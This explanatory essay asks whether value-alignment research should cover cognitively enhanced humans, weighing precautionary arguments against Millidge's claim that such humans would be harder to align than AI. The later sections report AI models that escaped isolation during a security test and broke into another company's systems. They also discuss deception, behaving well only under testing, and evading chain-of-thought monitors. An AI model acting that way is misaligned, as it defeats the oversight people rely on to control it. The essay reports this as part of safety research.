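# Should value-alignment research extend to enhanced humans?

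## What the question asks

Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's intellectual abilities above what they would otherwise have been, by genetic or other means. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue aims that people would accept. Much of that research starts from the worry that a system far more capable than its makers could do great harm if it had the wrong aims. Embryo selection, gene editing or some later technique might one day produce people far more capable than everyone else, but few researchers work on what such people would value. Work on ensuring that enhanced people have values compatible with everyone else's welfare can be called human alignment.

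### Good's argument, for machines and for people

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the worry about machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. AI alignment is more or less the attempt to meet that condition.

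In October 2014 a participant in an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, rewrote Good's passage with "person" in place of "machine", adding only the question "Does this work?" The rewrite appeared in the comments under Katja Grace's *SRG 4* (2014), the group's post on biological enhancement. The logic carries over, since improving people is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent person could therefore produce even better people, and nobody else would need to invent anything again. As in the original, there is a proviso that the first such person must be "docile enough" to explain to everyone else how to keep ultraintelligent people "under control".

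One participant replied that it worked about as well as the original. Another argued that surpassing everyone at everything is a very high bar, because even someone three standard deviations above the mathematician John von Neumann on IQ tests would lack the time and memory to be an expert in every field at once. Making a greater intelligence might also take resources that the ultraintelligent person does not have. A wasp could outclass all other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computer.

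These doubts apply to machines too, but they are probably stronger for people. Engineers can revise a program quickly and let copies of it specialise, whereas a person who designs better children has to wait a couple of decades for them to grow up. For people, the explosion is therefore the weaker half of the argument. The proviso doesn't depend on an explosion, since the values of even one generation much cleverer than the rest would matter to everybody.

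The proviso's wording is harder to apply to people, because "docile" and "under control", which sound like engineering terms for a machine, suggest servitude when applied to a person. Elsewhere in the same comments, a participant listed rebelling against well-meaning authorities among the ways clever people go wrong, and suggested that enhancement should aim to produce good decision-makers rather than intelligence alone. Someone replied, "I don't think I like the idea of genetic slavery."

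### What it would mean to align a person

In *Ant aligned humans*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explains alignment by imagining humans aligned with ants. Such humans would do what the ants want according to the ants' own concepts, rather than look after the ants as a human would understand it. In one of Conitzer's invented memoirs, a disease spreads that the humans could have checked if they had spent some time learning about the world. Conitzer writes that people usually picture aligned AI in the same way, with humans specifying what is important and keeping a significant degree of control over what happens.

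Much of the difficulty comes from the gap in ability. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) describes one half of the problem as overseeing systems that are smarter than the overseer, and remarks that overseeing less intelligent ones should not be that hard. Human alignment involves the same gap, but without most of the tools AI developers have. Developers can run a system thousands of times, alter its training, and delete it and start again, but nobody may do that to a child. Human alignment does start from a human brain and a human childhood, and the optimists base their case on that.

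Calling an enhanced person "aligned" means little without saying with whom, since a child perfectly aligned with a fanatical parent would be badly misaligned with everyone else. Compatibility with everyone else's welfare is a fairly undemanding standard, which leaves room for people to disagree with their parents, their government and most of their fellow citizens. Parents may want something narrower. A reader commenting on *Genomic emancipation*, an online essay, worried that parents who could choose their children's personalities would forcibly align them with their own values, and that those children would do the same to theirs. The reader later judged such lineages very unlikely but kept the rest of the objection.

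It also matters whether the person already exists when the enhancement is made. For an adult who becomes much more intelligent, the danger is value drift, in which the person comes to reject things that they and others had counted on. An embryo has no values yet, so the task is closer to ordinary upbringing, except that someone has also chosen part of the child's genome.

Genes are one possible means. A discussion of *Genetic enhancement as a cause area* considers selecting embryos against psychopathy and sadism, and *Thoughts on minimizing designer baby drama* proposes a law requiring designer babies to carry genes for compassion, benevolence and reflectiveness. Upbringing is another means, and the only one with a long record. Institutions such as schools and customs also shape what people care about, while courts and elections restrain those who do not care. Such restraint is not alignment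 in the strict sense, but it reduces the harm when alignment fails.

Another choice is whom to enhance. LWLW, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, suspects in *All of LWLW's Comments + Replies* that the people willing and able to complete all the steps required would lean towards power-seeking and dominance. If so, leaving enhancement to whoever wants it most would itself select for bad values.

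Selecting for character is older than any of these proposals. The Eugenics Record Office, which Charles Davenport founded in New York State in 1910, used a manual called the *Trait Book* to gather information on human traits. *Modular Ontologies for Genetically Modified People and their Bioethical Implications* (So, Sladek and Joly, 2024) recounts that the manual listed altruism alongside beauty and Huntington's disease. *From goodness to good looks* (So, 2021) traces how writers on germline modification often discussed giving people a kinder temperament before the 1980s and did so less afterwards. By the mid-1990s, the traits that bioethicists mentioned most still included intelligence but no longer kindness. The others were disease, resistance to infection, longevity, size, strength, eye colour, hair colour and beauty.

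So and colleagues also criticise the habit of treating traits as building blocks that a designer could pick individually without affecting the others. Anyone who treats traits this way assumes that a change in intelligence would leave values unchanged, and so overlooks much of what is at issue in human alignment.

### The routes to higher intelligence

Embryo selection means choosing among embryos that already exist. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs, and a laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo before anyone decides which to implant. *Is selecting better than modifying?* (v. Hammerstein, Eggel and Biller-Andorno, 2019) describes this as well-established medicine when the aim is to avoid severe genetic disease. To select for intelligence, the clinic would calculate a polygenic score for each embryo, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants,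 and the parents would choose the embryo with the highest score. The gain depends on how much the siblings' scores vary. On average, the best of ten draws from a normal distribution is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. So if the siblings' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 3 points, choosing among ten embryos raises predicted IQ by 4 or 5 points on average. Choosing among a hundred would raise it by only 7 or 8.

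Few IVF patients have close to a hundred embryos, because each round of treatment yields a limited number of eggs. Growing eggs and sperm from stem cells would remove that limit. Biologists would turn an ordinary cell, such as a skin cell, back into a stem cell, which can develop into many kinds of tissue, and then guide it to become an egg or sperm cell. More embryos bring diminishing returns, as the arithmetic above shows. The technique matters more because it would let breeders go from one generation to the next without waiting for anyone to grow up.

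That is the idea behind iterated embryo selection. Technicians would create a batch of embryos, keep the highest scorers, turn cells from those embryos into new eggs and sperm, combine these into the next batch, and repeat. Only an embryo from the last round would become a child. Each round reshuffles the variants, which gives technicians new combinations to select from, so the gains accumulate. Grace, summarising Bostrom, calls this method particularly interesting and reports that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

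Germline editing makes heritable changes to the DNA of an egg, a sperm cell or an embryo. It can introduce a variant that neither parent carries, which selection among their embryos cannot do. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui used it to try to create babies resistant to HIV, aiming for one specific variant of one gene. Intelligence is much harder to target, because thousands of variants may each have a small effect on it. Bostrom also discusses a kind of "spell-checking", in which editors would remove the harmful mutations that every human genome contains. According to v. Hammerstein and colleagues, modifying the human germline was illegal in many countries as of 2019. An edit that damaged someone's character could also be passed on to that person's descendants.

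Unlike the other methods, brain-computer interfaces would act on people who are already alive. An implant might give someone perfect recall or fast arithmetic. Bostrom doubts that this route leads to superintelligence, because implants carry substantial health risks, the eyes and ears are already hard to improve on as channels into the brain, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. One person also couldn't simply download another's knowledge, since each brain stores concepts in its own way. Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, likewise thinks large gains in adults would be tricky to achieve, because much of the variation in human ability arises in early brain development. Genetic methods avoid that obstacle, but they take decades to have an effect.

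### How much more intelligent

Definitions of enhancement do not settle what degree of enhancement the question covers. In 2017 the US National Academies described enhancement as a change in what is normal, either for humans in general or for the particular person before the change. In *Enhancement*, the legal scholar John Danaher distinguishes a functionalist definition, which measures a person against the normal human range, from a welfarist one, which counts anything that improves the person's own well-being. Neither of his definitions depends on what the enhanced person does to others.

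Modest enhancement means a gain of a few IQ points. Average test scores across whole populations rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and no research field was founded to align the values of the higher-scoring generations. Modest enhancement can still matter when many people have it, particularly at the extremes of the distribution, but it doesn't give any individual powers that are new to society.

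Strong enhancement means ability at or slightly above that of the greatest known scientists. Danaher's example of an enhanced person has an IQ of over 170, a level that about one person in 650,000 would reach if scores followed a normal curve exactly. Such people already exist, but the ability to produce them on purpose, perhaps in large numbers, would be new. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is an online survey of ways to do this, written in the hope of making many people who are very good at solving difficult problems.

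Radical enhancement means ability far outside the human range, which IQ tests can't measure. An IQ score indicates how rare a result is, and a score of 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above the average, or about one person in 10<sup>40</sup> on a normal curve. "An IQ of 300" can therefore only mean "very much cleverer than anybody", and claims about how such a person would think or feel are extrapolations from people with far less ability.

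People who disagree on this question often have different degrees of enhancement in mind. Authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, expect enhanced humans to share ordinary human values, but they are thinking of a small research team slightly smarter than Einstein. The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects enhanced humans to be harder to align than AI, but he is thinking of millions of people with IQs of 300 or more. Both could be right. A dozen people slightly smarter than Einstein would work among colleagues who could follow most of what they did, and would depend on those colleagues for money, equipment and company. Hubinger's oversight problem hardly arises in that case. It becomes overwhelming with millions of people at the level Millidge describes, who would need nobody's approval.

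### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that human alignment is a real problem may mean only that enhanced people could hold values that conflict with other people's welfare and could do serious harm by acting on them. This is hard to deny for radical enhancement and at least plausible for strong enhancement, but it doesn't imply anything about what anyone should do.

The claim that the problem deserves some research also assumes that research could find out something useful, such as whether intelligence and concern for others share genes, or which rules would keep would-be tyrants from using enhancement. A few researchers could start on these questions, and the case for paying them does not depend on the danger being likely.

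Anyone who claims that human alignment deserves effort comparable to AI alignment must compare how likely each danger is, how bad it would be, how soon it would arrive and how much early work could do about it. Timing alone could decide the matter. Shulman regards genetic engineering as relevant only to bets that AI will take a long time, because the effects of genetic engineering would come decades from now. A participant in the 2014 reading group wanted someone to investigate how efficiently money could speed up enhancement, but was "pretty sure" that none of the scarce resources for AI risk should go to it.

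"Comparable" effort could also mean two things, the same proportion as in AI or the same absolute amount. *SFF's HSEE grant round* describes a plan by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, to give $2–4 million in a single year to organisations that advance human self-enhancement and empowerment. The first meaning might involve setting aside part of such a budget for work on values, while the second would cost many times the whole grant round. The argument that a genius with bad values could do terrible damage supports the smaller sum fairly well, but it does not justify the larger one without evidence on likelihood, timing and what the research could achieve.

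## The precautionary case for working on values before raising intelligence

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for putting values first. In 2008 they argued that raising people's intelligence is too dangerous unless it is accompanied by moral enhancement, which means changing people's dispositions, by biological or other means, so that they act better. Neither philosopher objects to enhancement as such. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that Savulescu had earlier defended a moral obligation to provide enhancements that make lives go better, including cognitive ones.

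### How a few people could be enough

The argument begins with the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them to the same extent. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) gives the example of an ordinary driver, who could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd. Most drivers never get the chance to save that many, because they would have to be present at an emergency and able to end it. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization needed ten years and a programme in every country to eradicate it. Spreading the disease on purpose would take less time and much less medical knowledge.

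The examples reflect a general point about complicated things, which last only while many conditions hold. Removing any one of the countless conditions that keep a person alive is enough to kill them. A killer therefore causes the loss of all the good that the victim's future would have contained, while a rescuer preserves only one of the many conditions that future depends on. Persson and Savulescu call the extreme case ultimate harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth forever impossible. No benefit is as large, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

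The philosopher John Harris calls the claim about harming "manifestly absurd". His *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) disputes the whole argument, partly because if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, a good person can save it just as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu reply that the good person might have to do it again tomorrow, whereas the madman only has to succeed once. That seems right. But they also mention that pilots, doctors and chefs have hundreds of lives in their hands, and that laws and security measures keep them from abusing their position. So great harm can be easy to do and still be rare, and institutions have done much to keep it rare without changing anyone's character.

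Persson and Savulescu fear that science will outpace those institutions. In their view, the weapons that a few states acquired around the middle of the twentieth century could destroy the world. They expect many more people, "perhaps millions", to acquire such power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the science that makes this possible. Human moral psychology, meanwhile, evolved for life in small groups with simple tools. Even if only a tiny fraction of people are wicked enough to use the new weapons, a population of billions is bound to contain some.

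Killing millions of people falls far short of ultimate harm. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and defeat their attempts to respond. It also considers it likely that further breakthroughs will produce more devastating weapons. The argument is therefore stronger for very large disasters than for ultimate harm, though such disasters are reason enough to worry.

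Enhanced scientists of perfect character could publish a discovery that a malicious, unenhanced person then uses. If that is the danger, giving enhanced people good values would help only a little, perhaps by making them more careful about what they publish, and everyone else's values would matter more. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and want humanity as a whole to become morally better. Gordon and Ragonese (2022), in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, instead describe the danger as a corrupt minority who are themselves enhanced and so develop and use weapons more effectively. Only this second version gives a reason to work on the values of enhanced people in particular.

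### The arithmetic of a tiny minority

A simple formula shows why a very small proportion of bad people could matter. Suppose N people can attempt ultimate harm, and each has an independent probability p of doing so at some point in life. Each person has a 1 − p chance of never trying, so the chance that none of them tries is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

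Nobody knows p. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that it is one in a million.

| People able to attempt ultimate harm (N) | Chance that at least one attempts it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

With a million capable people, keeping the chance below 1% would require a p of about one in 100 million, a hundredth of its already very low value. Removing all malice from 99% of people, chosen at random, would roughly achieve this. But people who want to destroy the world are unlikely to volunteer for treatment, and if half of them avoided it, the chance would fall only from 63% to 39%. This creates pressure to make moral enhancement compulsory, which Persson and Savulescu endorsed in 2008 if the technology became available. Compulsion raises objections about freedom, which are a separate argument.

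The assumption of independence is doubtful, especially for people designed by the same clinic or raised in the same movement. In the extreme case, a shared flaw would lead either all million people or none of them to attempt ultimate harm. The chance of any attempt would then be p, or one in a million, rather than 63%. The expected number of attackers would still be one, but any attack would involve all million people, and a society that can stop a lone attacker could hardly stop a million at once.

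Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose p has a one in ten chance of being one in 100,000 and is otherwise zero. Its average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one attempt among a million people falls from 63% to about 10%. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the 63% chance of an attempt becomes a 0.1% chance of ultimate harm. The success rate depends partly on how clever the defenders are.

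The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumptions and are not forecasts. They do show that improving the average person achieves little if the number of capable people grows faster than p falls, and why it matters whether enhancement produces a dozen geniuses or a million.

### Can moral enhancement come first?

The difficulty is that nobody has a strong enough moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu said in 2008 that much more research was needed before drugs, surgery or genetic changes could make people more altruistic or just. Fenton uses this admission to pose a dilemma. If society holds back cognitive enhancement, it also holds back the science that moral enhancement requires, but if it goes ahead, it increases the powers of the malicious minority.

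Fenton thinks the dilemma looks so bad only because Persson and Savulescu undervalue science. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, because life is already good and further advances would improve it only slightly. Fenton replies that this holds only for some lucky people, and that many others live with disease, disability or failing crops. Enhancement may also benefit people other than the person enhanced. Fenton borrows the idea of network effects from the philosopher Allen Buchanan. These effects make one person's enhancement more valuable as other people get it too.

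Fenton's most interesting example is climate change, because it concerns survival, which Persson and Savulescu most want to protect. Enhanced scientists might find ways to reverse the effects of carbon, and enhanced economists might sell alternative energy to "brighter politicians". Without them, Fenton writes, people will almost certainly fail to find a solution. That is overstated, and the example supports enhancement by drugs better than genetic enhancement, since enhanced embryos would grow up too late to help much with an urgent problem. But Fenton is right that deciding not to enhance people also carries risks.

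Persson and Savulescu replied to Fenton in 2011 that their argument depends on giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe, not on a low estimate of the benefits of science. They also tried to justify that weight.

The precautionary case may not need to give catastrophes special weight. Expected utility theory recommends the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. Broome (2013) explains in *A Small Chance of Disaster* that this may not be the option most likely to turn out best, so a small chance of something terrible can decide the matter without any special weight. In the lottery, for example, a 2% chance of a gain outweighs a 1% chance of losing everything only if the gain is worth more than half of everything. Refusing a ticket that offers a small gain is therefore consistent with expected utility theory, although Fenton describes it as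 contrary to standard decision theory. Special weight also wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it would apply equally to the catastrophes that enhanced people might prevent.

Harris accused Persson and Savulescu of wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold until moral enhancement was perfect. They replied that they had claimed only that scientific progress is worse "in one respect" while moral enhancement is missing. In a later paper they go further, speculating that technological development has been for the worse overall since it first provided the means of ultimate harm, for as long as people cannot handle those means responsibly. They still do not recommend stopping, because moral enhancement, which they want urgently, needs science. They ask "Why can't we have both?" and propose directing some of the accelerated research towards moral enhancement.

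This avoids Fenton's dilemma but weakens the argument. The conclusion is now only that work on values should go on alongside raising intelligence, not that it must come first. It also leaves open how large a share of research "some" would be.

Gordon and Ragonese think there is a deeper problem, a "spinning wheel of delays" in which every safeguard has to wait for something else. Harris had already complained that waiting would mean more deaths from diseases that enhanced researchers might have cured. Gordon and Ragonese add that waiting would also delay moral enhancement itself. They propose that, at first, only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement should receive cognitive enhancement, under regulation. Once those researchers had developed a safe and effective method, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would first have to accept moral enhancement.

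On the assumptions in the table, this is a sensible plan. A thousand enhanced researchers would carry a 0.1% chance that one of them attempts ultimate harm, against 63% for a million enhanced members of the public. But the plan mainly protects against malicious people who are themselves enhanced. It does much less about a discovery that leaks out of the laboratory, and its entry requirement does nothing about malicious people who never seek enhancement. The plan would also be hard to apply to embryos. An adult can accept moral enhancement as a condition of cognitive enhancement, but parents would have to accept it for a child, and no researchers could be spared for the twenty years it takes to see how the child turns out.

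### Can values be improved separately?

So far both sides have assumed that intelligence and morality can be enhanced separately. Carter and Gordon deny this in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. They argue that every kind of enhancement is defined by its aim, and that cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing mind, which takes more than knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorises baseball statistics until he can no longer manage his friendships or everyday decisions. Derek knows more facts than most people, but his mind is not flourishing because he lacks wisdom. Most writers on wisdom hold that a wicked person cannot be wise. Carter and Gordon therefore conclude that anyone who really aims at cognitive enhancement already aims at something moral.

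They also argue in the other direction. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which involve emotions such as sympathy, gratitude and guilt. On a widely held view, emotions are at least partly judgements. Gratitude, for example, includes the judgement that somebody has done one a favour. If this view is right, moral enhancement that leaves cognition alone makes no sense.

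This may well be correct as a point about concepts, but it provides little protection. A polygenic score for intelligence predicts test performance, and a clinic that selects embryos by that score doesn't select for wisdom just because philosophers include wisdom in the definition of cognitive flourishing. If the resulting children were brilliant and callous, Carter and Gordon could deny that the clinic had truly enhanced them, but other people would still have to live with them. Carter and Gordon themselves call it implausible that cognitive enhancement is sufficient for moral enhancement.

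*Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* (Pavarini, McKeown and Singh, 2018) makes a more practical case that cognitive and moral abilities are intertwined. For example, a better attention span can improve moral behaviour, and dealing with other people can sharpen cognitive skills. How far this holds for intelligence in general is an empirical question, and the link would have to be very reliable to reassure anyone who worries about one person in a million.

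Carter and Gordon's practical advice still holds despite these doubts. They would drop the labels "moral" and "cognitive" and examine each proposed enhancement by its effects: whether it works, what else it changes, whether it would lead people to treat each other better or worse, and whether it raises the risk that somebody builds or uses destructive technology. Persson and Savulescu could accept all of these criteria, and research on human alignment would have to answer roughly the same questions.

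Nicholas Agar objects that moral enhancement could itself do damage. His paper *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015) responds to *Unfit for the Future*, the book in which Persson and Savulescu developed their argument. Moral judgement draws on several capacities, and a treatment that strengthens only some of them may make a person's judgement worse. Research on brain stimulation gives this some support. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* reports that such interventions are likely to affect particular capacities and therefore only some moral behaviour, sometimes in the wrong direction. More empathy, for example, may make people kinder to their own group and harsher in retaliating against outsiders.

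In a highly intelligent person, that combination could be worse than plain selfishness. That risk also counts against any plan to make enhanced people safe by selecting for one attractive trait. The law that *Thoughts on minimizing designer baby drama* proposes would at least require several good traits together, but nobody knows the right mixture. This is a reason to study the mixture before using it, through the kind of research Persson and Savulescu want, but it gives little reason to hurry to apply the results.

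### A treaty to protect the species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the health law and bioethics scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi call for a ban on all heritable changes. They borrow a precautionary principle from the environmental movement. Under their version, when an activity threatens human health or the environment, its proponents must show that it is more likely to be beneficial than harmful, whereas ordinarily its critics must show the harm. Annas and his colleagues argue that the only way to shift this burden is to outlaw the activity, so that its proponents have to get the law changed before they can begin. The ban would have to be international because scientists can move between countries.

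Annas and colleagues drafted a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species that would oblige governments to prevent anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm carrying an intentional heritable modification. Countries could not sign with reservations. Annas and colleagues also want to make both acts international crimes. They accept that such techniques could help in extraordinary circumstances, for example if a catastrophe left everyone sterile. But they hold that no scientist or company has the moral warrant to redesign humans. They believe only a body representing everyone on the planet should decide, and they see the United Nations as the only candidate.

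The draft warns that creating a new human species or subspecies "could easily lead to genocide or slavery", and that the altered people might be the ones to lose their rights. Persson and Savulescu worry about a few malicious individuals, but here whole groups would turn on each other, and nobody involved would need to be unusually wicked by the standards of their own side. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* suggests that this might begin if enhancement gave some people capacities so different from everyone else's that they no longer felt empathy or sympathy for the unenhanced.

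Bostrom replied to Annas and colleagues in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He doubts that enhancement would divide humanity into two camps, and expects a continuum of differently modified people that overlaps with the unmodified population. He also notes that the tallest 90% of the population could already join forces and kill or enslave the shortest tenth. They do not, which suggests that a well-organised society can hold together even when some group within it could destroy the rest. Peaceful countries already contain people of very unequal abilities, and their laws do not depend on everyone being equally strong or clever. Bostrom accepts that discrimination and inequality could become serious, and proposes laws and social norms to protect modified and unmodified people alike.

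This is a good answer for modest enhancement and probably for strong enhancement, but it is less reassuring about radical enhancement. The tall people in Bostrom's analogy have no great advantage in drafting laws, running armies or persuading voters, and they don't regard themselves as a group. Institutions restrain powerful people partly because others can understand what the powerful are doing, and the analogy doesn't show that courts and elections would still work without that understanding.

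Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord published another challenge to opponents of cognitive enhancement in 2006, called the reversal test. They ask anyone who thinks that raising a quantity such as intelligence would be bad overall whether lowering it would be good. An opponent who thinks that lowering it would also be bad has to explain why the present level is the best possible level or close to it. An opponent who can't may be biased towards the status quo.

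Bostrom and Ord support this with a story about a chemical that gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. People use a safe gene therapy to raise their intelligence by just enough to compensate. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which would leave everyone cleverer than before the accident. Few people would want to poison the water again to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord take that as a sign that much of the resistance to enhancement is resistance to change.

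Persson and Savulescu can give the explanation that the reversal test calls for. Lowering everyone's intelligence would not undo past discoveries, so nuclear weapons would remain, guarded by less competent people. Raising it might add new weapons. Both changes could therefore be bad, even if nothing else makes the present level ideal. But this explanation assumes that cleverer people would add more to the means of attack than to the means of defence, and Persson and Savulescu's examples of drivers and smallpox don't establish that. The reversal test is useful here because it exposes this assumption. It is less useful for radical enhancement, where the worry is about an unfamiliar kind of person rather than a small rise in everyone's intelligence.

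### What precaution permits

Precautionary principles vary in strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992, an international statement on the environment, contains a mild one. It says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Annas and colleagues adopt a much stronger version, which prohibits an activity until its proponents show that it is "more likely to be beneficial than harmful". Yet an enhancement with a 99% chance of doing good and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass this test. Broome's point about small chances of disaster applies here, because a test that protects against unlikely catastrophes has to account for how bad the outcomes are as well as which is more likely.

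A ban would also miss some of the routes to higher intelligence. The draft treaty prohibits pregnancies with modified embryos, so embryo selection, the most readily available method, would remain legal because it only involves choosing among unmodified embryos. An earlier draft listed licensing clinics that screen embryos among further issues for countries to consider, but the treaty itself requires only that governments regulate such clinics for consent, safety and ethics. Iterated embryo selection might also remain legal if lawyers decided that reshuffling natural variants is not a modification.

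Governments have also struggled to agree. A European convention already bars interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants, as *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* recounts, even to prevent a lethal disease, but it binds only the countries that have joined it. At the United Nations, France and Germany proposed a treaty against human cloning, which has much less support than making children more intelligent. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), the committee responsible voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks for two years. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

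A moratorium is less demanding, and can be worthwhile if people use the time. A US advisory commission recommended a five-year moratorium on human cloning in 1997, and five years later Annas and colleagues reasonably asked what anyone had learned in the meantime. Waiting can also add risk. Suppose, again only for illustration, that enhanced people would reduce the yearly risk of some global catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. A moratorium that delayed their arrival by twenty years would then add about one percentage point of risk. It would be worthwhile on safety grounds only if what people learned during it reduced the danger from enhancement by more than that, and they would probably learn nothing if nobody did any research.

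Justifying research takes far weaker assumptions than justifying a slowdown, and a mild precautionary principle like the Rio Declaration's is enough. Fenton's dilemma barely applies, because studying enhanced people's values doesn't require anyone to slow down.

The precautionary case does not show that human alignment deserves effort comparable to AI alignment. Precautionary principles help people decide which dangers to take seriously before the evidence is conclusive, but they are much less help in dividing money between two dangers that both qualify. Dividing it requires estimating probabilities, which precautionary arguments are meant to avoid relying on.

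If each doubling of the money spent on either problem removes the same share of its original danger, a fixed budget is best divided in proportion to the two dangers. If misaligned AI is ten times as dangerous, human alignment should get one pound for every ten that go to AI. That would be far more than it gets now, but hardly comparable to the effort on AI. If early research on enhanced people's values is also half as effective, because its subjects won't exist for decades, human alignment should get fifty pence for every ten pounds that go to AI.

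Persson and Savulescu's argument would support equal effort only if several other things were also true. Enhanced people would have to add a great deal to the danger that ordinary people with modern weapons already pose. Most of the added danger would have to come from the values of the enhanced, since work on those values can do little about discoveries that ordinary people misuse. Researchers would have to be able to influence those values decades in advance. Finally, the danger would have to be about as large, and as easy to reduce, as the danger from AI, which Persson and Savulescu themselves list among the technologies that could destroy life on Earth.

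## The case that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI

Some people who worry about AI would like to enhance humans first, so that much smarter researchers can work out how to make advanced AI safe. Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that this plan would replace one alignment problem with a worse one. Millidge imagines using iterated embryo selection on an industrial scale to produce millions of people with IQs of 300 or more. They would soon do most of the important science and run much of the economy, and everyone else would come to depend on their decisions. If they had bad values, ordinary people might slowly lose all influence over their own future, or even die out, as many researchers fear could happen with misaligned AI.

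### Selfishness, deceit and power

AI researchers disagree about whether advanced systems will seek power or deceive the people who train them. Millidge thinks the question is settled for humans, who already have the traits that researchers fear in AI. People have innate drives for survival, power, pleasure and status, which often conflict with the common good. Intelligent psychopaths can plan betrayals and coups, and can behave well for as long as anyone is testing them. Even people with good values may lose them after years of great wealth or power.

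All this is true of some people, but selfish drives also make people easier to restrain. Someone who wants comfort, company and a good reputation has a lot to lose by breaking the law, while it is much less clear what a court could threaten a program with. Legal threats would work less well on people who can outwit the court, so this argument is more reassuring about strong enhancement than radical enhancement.

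The contrast with AI has also weakened since Millidge wrote, because researchers now know of bad behaviour in AI, where before they only suspected it, as well as in people. In July 2026, research models at the AI company OpenAI got around the measures that isolated them during a security test and broke into some systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu's *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, recounts the incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident during its own testing. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) states that "alignment is not solved".

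Most of Millidge's argument is about control rather than character. Millidge lists six advantages that AI developers have over anyone trying to align people.

### Knowing how the system learns

Developers wrote the AI system's learning algorithm, and they know what data it learned from and what behaviour the training rewarded. Millidge expects this to remain true of much more capable systems, and thinks researchers will probably have some idea where in the system to look for its values. Nobody knows what learning algorithm the brain uses or how it represents rewards.

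Controlling the genome alone is harder still, because a designer would have to know in fine detail how genetic differences affect character. Millidge thinks this is at least as hard as working out how an algorithm and data produce an AI system's behaviour. Experiments could help, but it would be unethical to create babies with particular genomes just to see how they turn out, so researchers mostly have to look for correlations among existing people, very few of whom come close to the abilities in question.

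So far, knowing the algorithm has helped developers understand what a system has learned less than one might hope. Similarly, a biologist can understand natural selection and still not know what a particular animal will do next. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, begins with a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 2025) explains why the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help to make advanced AI go well.

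The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has made a similar change. It used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them down into parts a person could understand. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Neither team has shown that full understanding is impossible, and both may simply want to be useful sooner. But their decisions suggest that Millidge was too optimistic about how much of a system's mind its makers would understand by the time it became very powerful.

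### Reading the system's reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and developers can read this "chain of thought". Millidge regards this as the easy case. If a system instead reasoned in strings of numbers that no person can read directly, researchers could still train simple classifiers to detect particular ideas in them, or feed the numbers back into a copy of the system and ask it what they mean. They could do this without giving the system any sign that it was being monitored. Brain scanners can recover a few images, words and decisions from people under laboratory conditions, but they are far too crude to reveal a plot, and people notice when they are being scanned.

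Of the six advantages, this one has weakened the most. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* already described it as fragile in July 2025, because reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good results, could gradually make the written reasoning less legible or less faithful to how the system reaches its decisions. There was still good news in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over their written reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide anything there.

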